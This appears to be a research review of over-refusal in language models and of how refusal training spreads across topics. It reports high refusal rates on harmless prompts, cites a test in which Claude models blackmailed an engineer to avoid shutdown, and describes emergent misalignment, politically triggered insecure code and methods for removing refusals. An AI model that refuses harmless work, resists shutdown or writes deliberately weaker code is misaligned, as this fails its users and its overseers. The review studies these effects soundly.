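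| Real discrimination, nonsense group | Why white grapes should not have kids | 60 | 16 | 0 |
| Nonsense discrimination, real group | Why a group of people can't time-travel | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| Historical event | The Trail of Tears | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Public information | The Queen's date of birth | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Fictional person's private data | James Bond's social security number | 44 | 36 | 52 |

Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its system prompt and 14% without it. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to *lexical overfitting*, in which a model reacts to particular words or phrases instead of the whole question. GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of the harmful questions but only 6.4% of the harmless ones, so a model could refuse dangerous requests without refusing many that only looked dangerous.

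*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate harmless prompts that test for false refusals. One model wrote 2,000 harmful requests on each of ten topics and rewrote each one as five harmless requests. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts shows whether a model avoids false refusals by answering everything.

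Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But a model's refusals of harmless prompts could rise by more or less than its refusals of harmful ones. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, its refusals rose by about 35 points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. The same instruction raised Mistral Large's refusals by about 20 points on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones.

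Current models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest but still refuse many harder ones. The figures below are percentages from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), which tested six public models in August 2026. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and StrongREJECT is a set of harmful ones. Except in the second row, the figures count only refusals written by the model itself.

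| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, with filter blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 97.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

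Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash refuse similar shares of the harmful prompts, but Haiku refuses nearly five times as many of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. Both models get the same prompts, so the subject matter can't explain the gap, and Haiku could probably avoid some of its refusals of harmless prompts. For Opus 5, a filter blocks about three-quarters of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that go unanswered, so retraining the model would leave most of them unanswered.

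### Refusal triggers

The harmless parts of a harmful request can include more than single words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (March 2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues studied everything that remains of a request once the harmful part is removed, which they call a *refusal trigger*. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request with those events but without the harm. They kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely".

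They then made three looser versions of each trigger. The first paraphrases it but keeps every person, object and action, the second may drop one of these, and the third may drop any number. They tested a version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt it refused before and after new refusal training. The last column shows results when harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training.

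| Prompt | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Paraphrase | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The model refused less often as the prompts became less similar to the training requests. Paraphrasing alone made almost no difference, which suggests that the model had learned more than exact phrasing. But the paraphrase in Xue and colleagues' example keeps the filing cabinet, the documents and the word "legally", so the result doesn't show whether the model was responding to key words or to meaning.

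They also looked for the same pattern inside a model. They trained Llama 2 only on refusals, gave it everyday requests, and measured the cosine similarity between its representations of each request and of the triggers, taken at the last token and averaged from the fifteenth layer onward. Requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than requests it answered, whether the comparison used the nearest 5, 10, 15 or 20. This fits the internal definition of entanglement, in which damage spreads through similar representations. It is only a correlation, though, and some other shared feature, such as asking for instructions, could make a request both closer to the triggers and more likely to be refused.

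Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. Xue and colleagues repeated the refusal training with two sets of harmless examples: Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions and answers, and a set of only 248 harmless requests built from the triggers. The table gives the results, in percent, for the same Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before refusal training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 trigger examples |
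|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database programming tasks refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

With the general examples, the model refused almost every maths problem. This is collateral refusal far from the target, since a problem about sharing apples has nothing to do with stealing documents. It nearly disappeared when the developer used better examples, which supports the hypothesis that careless training causes most of the damage. Refusals of prompts that resemble harmful ones fell much less, so entanglement may still cause some of it.

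The model trained on trigger examples answered more harmful requests than the one trained on general examples, so the two aren't equally restricted. That difference is too small to explain the fall in maths refusals from 96% to 1%, but it may account for some of the improvement elsewhere. How often the model refused questions far from the restricted topic also depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of giving the model answers to copy, it refused no maths problems with either set of examples. It still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts with the general examples and 57.1% with the trigger examples.

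Similarity to the triggers seems to have helped, rather than the small size of the set. When the harmless examples came from triggers with one element dropped, the model refused 54.6% of everyday requests, almost as many as with Alpaca. A developer who wants to restrict virology without making the model refuse medical questions should therefore train it to answer questions that closely resemble the forbidden ones, since general conversation is a poor substitute.

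### Attaching a refusal to one word

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the refusals instead of the harmless examples. A typical refusal has a stock opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. They trained base models on the same 256 harmful requests, paired with different parts of the refusal, alongside 1,024 ordinary instructions.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on the opening and the reason together, and 71% after training on the reason alone. Its answers to harmful requests stayed rare, at 2% on one test and 2–6% on another. When every reason began with a friendly "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of the XSTest questions. It answered 55% when the wording of the apology varied. The model seems to easily learn to associate a fixed opening with superficial features of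 a request.

To see which features mattered most, Kim and Kim removed parts of 79 harmless prompts and measured how each model's uncertainty about its first word changed. The most influential part was a risky word in 48 prompts for the model trained with stock openings, and in none for the model trained only on reasons.

They then tried to create this effect one word at a time, training a separate model for each of "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". The training data for every model had the same 256 harmful requests and the same reasons, but the stock refusal appeared only in the roughly 51 answers to requests containing that model's word. They tested each word with 50 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage that each model answered.

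| Word with the stock refusal | Drug prompts | Kill prompts | Money prompts | Steal prompts | Shoot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82 | 60 | 64 | 88 |
| Drug | 70 | 86 | 42 | 70 | 88 |
| Kill | 80 | 76 | 42 | 64 | 88 |
| Money | 86 | 80 | 36 | 64 | 88 |
| Steal | 86 | 84 | 42 | 52 | 90 |
| Shoot | 80 | 80 | 42 | 64 | 72 |

Each model answered fewer prompts containing its own word, with drops of 6 to 24 points. Apart from the money prompts, its results on the other words ranged from 2 points lower to 6 points higher than those of the model with no stock refusals. Most of the extra refusals were therefore on prompts containing the model's own word. This is close to a direct test of whether a narrow cue has narrow side effects, because the requests, the reasons and the starting model stay the same and the main change is the word that accompanies the stock refusal.

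The money prompts are an exception. Compliance on them fell from 60% to 42% whichever other word was paired with the stock refusal, so only 6 points of the "money" model's 24-point drop are specific to its word. Any stock refusal in the training data may be enough to make the model refuse more of these prompts, which it already refused most often.

The samples are also small, so the 6-point drops beyond the general fall for "kill" and "money" amount to three prompts each. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss as chance. For all five words, the model trained to refuse on that word scored lower than the other four on prompts containing it. If the models had scored at random, this would happen about once in 3,000 experiments.

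The experiment shows how a stock phrase can spread refusals to harmless uses of a word, but it doesn't isolate the full effect of a restriction. Every model learned to decline all 256 harmful requests, with or without the apology, and the model with no stock refusals still failed to answer 12–40% of the harmless prompts. The experiment is less informative about why "money" prompts were harder than "shoot" prompts to begin with.

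### The refusal direction

Refusals seem to depend partly on internal machinery that they share, as well as on separate word associations, so a developer may not be able to correct them one by one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave each of 13 models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They defined the *refusal direction* as the difference between the model's average representations of the two groups just before it answers.

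Adding this direction to a model's internal activity made it refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one version of Gemma refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The effect appeared in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Raising scores along a shared direction could cause collateral refusals. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 0.5 along the refusal direction. A request for bomb-making instructions scores 0.9, the Python question 0.4 and a question about yoga 0.1. If training adds 0.2 to every score, the model starts refusing the Python question. If it adds 0.5, the model refuses the yoga question too. This would help explain why models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. To avoid the trade-off, training has to separate the scores of harmful and harmless requests instead of raising them all. Training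 on harmless examples built from triggers may separate them.

Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control it. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, also cited there, found the same year that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. If models can also refuse requests they represent as harmless, that may explain some collateral refusals.

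Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of help with crime, and of tasks the model can't do. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlap but are far from identical. Yet strengthening any one of them made three small models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the strength used for Gemma 2 9B, the model refused at least 92% of each group, whichever direction was strengthened. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether it mentioned danger, morality or the model's lack of a body.

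When a model refuses almost everything, the directions have little room to differ in their effects, but Joad and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they added the directions more weakly. They explain it by a core of internal features shared across many kinds of refusal, along with other features specific to a subject or style. Refusals of two topics could therefore be entangled even if the model's knowledge of them is separate. But adding a direction by hand is much cruder than training, so this doesn't establish how far a refusal trained on one topic would spread to others.

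### Do some topics suffer more?

OR-Bench's refusal rates by topic offer little support for the idea that shared vocabulary is the main cause. If it were, models should refuse harmless questions more often on topics whose words have many innocent uses. The table shows average refusal rates on the hard subset, in percent, for three families of models from 2024.

| Topic | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen 1.5 |
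|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 8.9 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| Illegal activity | 11.4 | 61.6 | 44.6 |
| Privacy | 16.0 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| Self-harm | 15.6 | 64.5 | 33.3 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 25.9 | 42.2 |
| Violence | 13.6 | 58.1 | 37.8 |

Of the ten topics, self-harm was the one Llama 3 refused most often and Qwen 1.5 refused least often. Both models received the same prompts, so the harmless uses of a topic's vocabulary can't alone determine how often a model refuses harmless questions near that topic. What each developer chose to restrict, and the examples it used, probably matter more.

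These rates also can't show how often a model refuses ordinary questions on each topic, because the hard subset contains only prompts that several models had already refused. A proper test would count how often each topic's characteristic words occur in harmless text, train the same model to refuse each topic equally well, and compare how often it also refuses harmless questions. The five-word experiment comes closest to this, but five words are too few. "Shoot" and "money" both have many innocent uses, yet before stock refusals were added to the training data, the model answered 88% of the harmless "shoot" prompts and only 60% of the harmless "money" prompts.

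Refusal rates on harmless questions can vary widely within biology. *HealMed* (2026) put ordinary medical questions to four models from OpenAI and Google in nine languages, and no model refused more than 0.44% of them overall. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 12 harmless biology research prompts, five times each, and it refused 91.7% of the time. Medicine and biological research share a lot of vocabulary, so shared words alone can't explain the gap.

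The comparison varies the model as well as the topic, since HealMed's refusal figures don't cover Anthropic's models. Refusal rates clearly depend on the model. On the full set of research prompts, which also includes riskier ones, Opus 4.7 refused 97.2%, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused less than 1%. Framing also affects refusal rates, and one alternative framing raised Nova Pro's from 0.6% to 86.7%.

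### Shared words and shared meaning

XSTest's questions can be roughly sorted by these two kinds of overlap. Two types use a risky word in a harmless sense, as in questions about coke or exploding with laughter. Four others use the word in its dangerous sense but make a harmless request, as in questions about gutting a fish, weapons in Minecraft, LSD or historical atrocities. Llama 2 fully refused an average of 20% of the questions in the first two types and 52% in the other four. If partial refusals also count, the averages are almost equal, at 66% and 64%.

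The partial refusals explain the difference. When asked how to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 first declined to suggest anything harmful and then listed ways to pass the time. A word shared with harmful requests often triggered at least a partial refusal, but the model was more likely to refuse fully when the dangerous meaning was also present. The averages are only suggestive because they come from one old model and 25 questions of each type.

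Newer models' refusals seem to depend more on what the user wants to obtain. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests. If rewriting had made no difference, chance variation in the models' answers would have produced only about 29 such cases. The topic alone therefore did not cause the refusals, though the original requests were deliberately borderline and the rewrites also changed some of the wording.

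Better training can fix confusion between words. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's questions in 2023, while none of the six models that Jordan tested in 2026 refused more than 3%. Overlap in meaning is harder to remove because a useful answer may itself be dangerous. A gene therapy researcher and someone trying to make a weapon could use exactly the same words to request a procedure for engineering a viral vector, so training on harmless uses of "virus" would not let a model tell their requests apart from the text alone.

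## Does changing refusals on one topic change behaviour on others?

Sometimes a developer wants to loosen a restriction. For example, a company that tests networks for weaknesses may need a model that will write an attack script but still refuse to help build a bomb. Although these two topics have few facts in common, changing refusals on one topic could change the model's behaviour on others if refusals depend partly on shared mechanisms, as the work on refusal directions suggests.

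### Removing refusals on one topic

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, removed refusals on one topic and measured the effect on seven. They used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For cybersecurity, they gave each model 1,400 requests for help with attacks and kept the 620 (Mistral) or 700 (Qwen) that it refused. For safety (meaning physical safety), they took 637 prompts from public collections of harmful requests. They then used NPO, the relative of gradient ascent, to make each model's own refusals less likely, so they needed no examples of harmful answers.

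The table shows the percentage of test prompts that Mistral refused. For bias and toxicity, it shows the percentage of answers that another language model did not classify as biased or toxic. The last column shows results when training also included examples of refusals on the other topics.

| Topic | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, others retained |
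|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Physical safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 94 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had one large side effect, a 30-point drop on physical safety. Removing safety refusals changed far more. Mistral then refused only 10% of the cybersecurity requests, a lower rate than on the safety requests it had trained on, and gave many more biased answers.

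Mushtaq and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates harmful answers written by a less restricted model, giving four combinations of model and method. Removing cybersecurity refusals lowered the average score across the five topics that were never targeted by 2 to 3 points, while removing safety refusals lowered it by 20 to 32 points. The gap appears in every combination, so one badly chosen method is unlikely to explain it. A stronger intervention doesn't explain the gap on Mistral either, because unlearning removed about nine-tenths of the cybersecurity refusals but only about three-fifths of the safety refusals.

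The training prompts may explain part of the difference. The cybersecurity prompts came from a single test and covered two kinds of request, while the safety prompts came from several collections, and more varied training might spread further whatever the topic. Physical safety also overlaps with some of the other topics by definition, since bad medical advice can injure people. That overlap can't explain the rise in biased answers, because the bias test consists of questions such as which of two people of different religions probably planted a bomb, when the text gives no way to tell.

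The comparison is harder to interpret on Qwen because Mushtaq and colleagues trained it differently for safety than for cybersecurity. They first trained a small set of added parameters for both topics, but on safety the model began refusing in computer code instead of words. Asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it returned a web page with the error "403 Forbidden". They then retrained all of Qwen's parameters for safety, which could itself have widened the effect.

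### Behaviour can change while ability stays the same

Mistral's MMLU score fell by 0.3 points after its cybersecurity refusals were removed and by 1.1 after its safety refusals were removed. Qwen's fell by 0.2 points in both cases. A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen little sign that a model had begun to give biased answers.

The losses are small partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions of each model whose accuracy on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. Even so, these results show that a model's behaviour can change a great deal with little loss of ability. A model can also lose ability and change its behaviour on other topics at the same time. Fine-tuning Qwen on harmful safety answers lowered its MMLU score by 6 points and affected its behaviour on other topics more than unlearning did.

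Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) is further evidence that training can change behaviour without much loss of ability. Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, one at a time, and for all ten it found changes that improved the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities. But training that leaves capabilities intact could still have side effects on other behaviour. It would take a separate test to find out whether, for example, training against privacy violations also makes a model more or less likely to flatter its users.

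Removing safety refusals could also have the benefit of reducing refusals of harmless questions. Qwen's refusal rate on the harmless questions in XSTest fell from 51.5% to 10.5% after safety refusals were removed. The starting rate is suspiciously high, well above even Llama 2's rate of full refusals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Mistral's rate fell only from 42% to 34.5%.

### Was the spread predictable?

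Before changing the models, Mushtaq and colleagues also measured how similar the topics' internal representations were. For 200 prompts on each topic, they recorded the representation of the last token at the fifth layer. They chose that layer because earlier research suggested that models determine whether to refuse at around that stage. For each target topic, they found the main direction along which its representations varied, then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the representations of prompts on the other topics.

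In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other topic. The side effects followed much the same pattern. This measure compares one topic's direction with another topic's prompts, so unlike the cosine between two concept directions, it can change when the topics are swapped, as the side effects did.

With only two target topics, though, the match could easily be a coincidence. Mushtaq and colleagues describe the relation as a correlation but give no coefficient, and they chose a single layer. There is also at least one exception, because Mistral's toxicity score fell by only 3.5 points even though the safety direction overlapped with the toxicity prompts too. A more convincing test would remove refusals on all seven topics in turn and check whether similarity predicts the 42 side effects.

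A simple example shows why refusals on similar topics might change together. Suppose a language model adds two numbers for each request, one for the danger common to all harmful requests and one for the particular topic, and refuses if the total is above 0.5. A request to break into a network scores 0.4 + 0.3, and so does a request for a bomb recipe. A developer can make the model answer the first request by lowering the cybersecurity number by 0.3, which leaves the bomb recipe at 0.7. Lowering the common number by 0.3 works equally well on the first request, but it also lowers the bomb recipe to 0.4, so the model answers both. Training on cybersecurity requests alone does not favour the narrower change.

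If most of the physical safety score comes from a component shared by all topics, removing refusals on physical safety would mostly mean lowering that component, which would weaken refusals on every topic. This would fit the results, but Mushtaq and colleagues did not look for a shared component.

### Restoring the other refusals

In the simple model, adding refusals of bomb requests to the training data would prevent the broader change. Mushtaq and colleagues tried this remedy by repeating the training with a retain set of refusals on the other topics, in equal proportions, and some harmless everyday requests.

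On Mistral, this fully restored the cybersecurity refusals but raised the bias score only from 39.5% to 56.5%, compared with 96.5% originally. On Qwen, it raised cybersecurity refusals from 13% to 55%, still far below the original 93%.

Fine-tuning with the same kind of retain set worked better than unlearning. Mistral's safety refusals fell further, to 28%, while its bias score returned to 96% and its cybersecurity refusals rose from their original 67% to 99%. So whatever the two topics share inside Mistral, a single round of training can make even a fairly small model much more willing to answer on one and much less willing on the other. Both models lost some general ability, with MMLU scores falling 3 points for Mistral and almost 9 for Qwen. Qwen's cybersecurity and bias scores also stayed 18 and 15 points below where they had started.

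These results give some support to both hypotheses about side effects. Without a retain set, the side effects depended heavily on which topic was restricted, under both methods. With a retain set, most of the side effects on Mistral remained under one method but not the other. But the retain set covered the same topics as the tests, so the results are little evidence of what would happen to a topic that the developer forgot to include.

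Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals, whereas most developers who restrict a topic want to add them, which may not have the opposite effects. The rise in cybersecurity refusals to 99% comes from examples on that topic, so it doesn't show how far a new refusal would spread to other topics by itself.

### Does behaviour spread by subject or by task?

The increase in biased answers resembles *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained only to write insecure code may endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. One explanation it cites is that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than they learn to behave badly in only one area. Another is that the new training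 wears away the earlier safety training.

Most earlier studies varied the subject of the test questions but kept to one type of request, such as asking for advice. Askin and colleagues varied both, combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to make 12 sets of prompts. They trained a separate model on bad answers from each set, then tested every model on all 12. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but harmful, false or unhelpful.

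Bad behaviour spread more readily between subjects than between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine also tended to tutor badly in finance, but was less likely to write bad critiques. Advising and tutoring were an exception and strongly affected each other. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

Part of this pattern may come from the prompts. A question about a risky investment leaves room for a plausible but harmful answer, while a summary of a mathematical passage can hardly go wrong without becoming incoherent. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for such answers, and the trained model gave more bad answers to prompts that left more room. The tendency to misbehave may therefore have spread to summaries even if the model rarely writes bad ones.

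To avoid this problem, they built an artificial language in which they could set the similarity between tasks separately from the similarity between subjects. Every task had two equally coherent answers, one of which they labelled "misaligned". They trained a small model from scratch to give the "aligned" answers, then retrained it to give the "misaligned" ones for one task and one subject. The "misaligned" answers spread even to dissimilar subjects as long as the task stayed the same. They spread much less when the task changed, even between similar subjects.

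The change also spread further in tasks that the small model performed more accurately. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model may handle a well-learned task in the same way whatever the subject, so retraining it on one subject affects the others. If so, retraining could have wider side effects in a larger model, because it has learned more tasks well. But the correlation comes from only six artificial tasks and has not been shown to hold for ordinary language.

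The finding about tasks is a tendency, and subject can matter too. In another experiment, a model learned from a "teacher" model that had learned to give bad medical tutoring. It then gave misaligned answers to 75% of requests for medical advice, 45% of requests for tutoring in finance and 26% of requests to summarise texts about sport. Misaligned answers were therefore more common on a related task in the same subject than on the same task in another subject.

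The side effects of a restriction may therefore depend on the kind of request as well as the subject. A model that has learned to decline step-by-step laboratory instructions in virology may also refuse such instructions more often in chemistry or electronics, yet still summarise a paper on viruses. A developer who looked for side effects only in medicine, because it is close to virology, could miss this. Jordan's results, in which models declined requests for something usable but explained the same topic, are consistent with this pattern. Askin and colleagues studied bad answers, however, and refusals may spread differently.

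Task similarity also explains only part of what Mushtaq and colleagues found. Requests for help with a cyberattack and with a physical attack both ask for harmful assistance, so a link between them makes sense. But deciding which of two people is more likely to be a terrorist is quite a different task, and the bias score still fell as far as the cybersecurity score did.

Good behaviour spread more evenly than bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues trained the misaligned models further on good answers from a single combination of subject and task. Almost any combination reduced misaligned answers to near zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. They suggest that extensive safety training before the experiment may have made good behaviour easier to restore. If so, a new restriction might not spread as widely. The result is still a reason to doubt that experiments on removing refusals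 reveal the side effects of adding them.

### Censored topics and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically censored topics such as Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The effect appeared even though political censorship looks like an isolated restriction, since knowing about Falun Gong doesn't help anyone store passwords safely.

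CrowdStrike ran the open version of the model, with 671 billion parameters, outside DeepSeek's app, so any filters in the app could not affect the results. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 short descriptions of the customer to put before them, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". One description was left blank. The model answered each combination of task and description five times, and a second language model rated the security of the code. In a sample of 85 answers, the second model agreed with a human expert 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

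With no description of the customer, 19% of the answers had serious security flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for customers associated with the Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

The Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the original rate. Among 120 descriptions, chance could produce one or two increases that large, and CrowdStrike gives a rate only for this one. A cluster of increases around politically sensitive names would be much harder to explain by chance. CrowdStrike says it found such a cluster, and that a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same biases, often more strongly. Readers would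 need the rates for all the descriptions, and for the Western models CrowdStrike tested, to judge how strong that pattern is.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Severe flaws appeared every time CrowdStrike repeated the request. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

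CrowdStrike tentatively explains this as a form of emergent misalignment. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not teach the model to sabotage code.

The insecure code might also be a kind of partial refusal. When the customer was Falun Gong, R1 declined to write any code in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. A weaker tendency to refuse might make the code worse without stopping R1 from writing it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a similar effect in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. A feature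 associated with refusal was drawing attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model still had the knowledge but the tendency to refuse interfered with its use. Nobody has shown that this happens in R1, and a statement of harmful intent is a much stronger cue than the name of a region.

A third possibility is that R1 picked up the bias from ordinary training data rather than from censorship. If the web pages in that data that mention Tibet or the Uyghurs contain simpler or older code, the model could have learned to imitate it. Western models trained on similar pages should then show the same bias. The best way to decide between the explanations would be to compare R1 with a version from before the political training, but CrowdStrike had no such version to test.

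Even if censorship is the cause, the harm is limited. R1 wrote good code when the prompt didn't mention a sensitive topic, and CrowdStrike considers it a capable programming model overall. Its code got worse when an unrelated request contained words from the restricted topic, much as a word like "kill" can make a model refuse a harmless request. Flawed code is harder to notice than a refusal, because a website with a missing security check may still seem to work.

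### Training that stays narrow

Other evidence suggests that training often changes behaviour less widely than developers want. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude models in fictional dilemmas sometimes acted unethically to reach a goal, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop this, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

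Training Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas like those in the test, with answers in which the model behaved well, lowered its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of the same data to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of different situations. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training.

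Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Although these conversations are quite unlike the test, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases. This model also did best in an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, as the rate of bad behaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

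Training aimed at the same fault can therefore have narrow or broad effects, depending on the examples. That agrees with the hypothesis that method matters more than topic, although Kutasov and colleagues changed a model's general behaviour rather than restricting a subject.

Anthropic's experience since then suggests that narrow effects are common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's assessment in a note about a team's plans, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it draws on work with much larger models than Mistral-7B.

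A developer who wants a model to decline dangerous virology requests would be glad if the training changed nothing else. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on answers that explained the principles had wider effects than training on plain refusals, which might be a reason to prefer plain refusals when restricting a single topic. But Kim and Kim found that training on reasons alone led to fewer refusals of harmless questions than training on refusals with a stock apology. Both results would make sense if reasons help a model recognise which cases a rule covers, so that it applies the rule in unfamiliar settings but not to harmless requests that merely look similar. A developer could test this by training a model to refuse virology requests, with and without reasons, and then measuring its behaviour on the other topics.

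## Does safety training lower scores on unrelated tasks, and is entanglement the cause?

Safety training can reduce a model's ability in subjects that nobody meant to restrict, such as mathematics. Entanglement seems an unlikely cause, because algebra shares few facts with bomb-making. The loss could instead come from how developers train the model.

### The first alignment taxes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues described a general worry that alignment would impose a "tax" on performance. They tested a very mild form of alignment, a long prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code but improved the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models of all sizes did slightly worse on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word,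 though the test's formatting affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger measures might still lower performance.

OpenAI found such a drop in scores the following year. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that people preferred. The table shows scores for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

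| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about details in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in text like GPT-3's original training data recovered most of the loss. It worked less well without worked examples in the prompt: the DROP score stayed at 15, compared with 28 for GPT-3. In a smaller model, Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for differing from the original model's predictions, but even 100 times the usual strength didn't fully restore the scores.

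Ouyang and colleagues didn't restrict any topic, so a restriction can't explain these losses. They prioritized helpfulness in their training data, and the resulting model tended to follow harmful instructions too. An alignment tax can therefore arise without a restricted topic.

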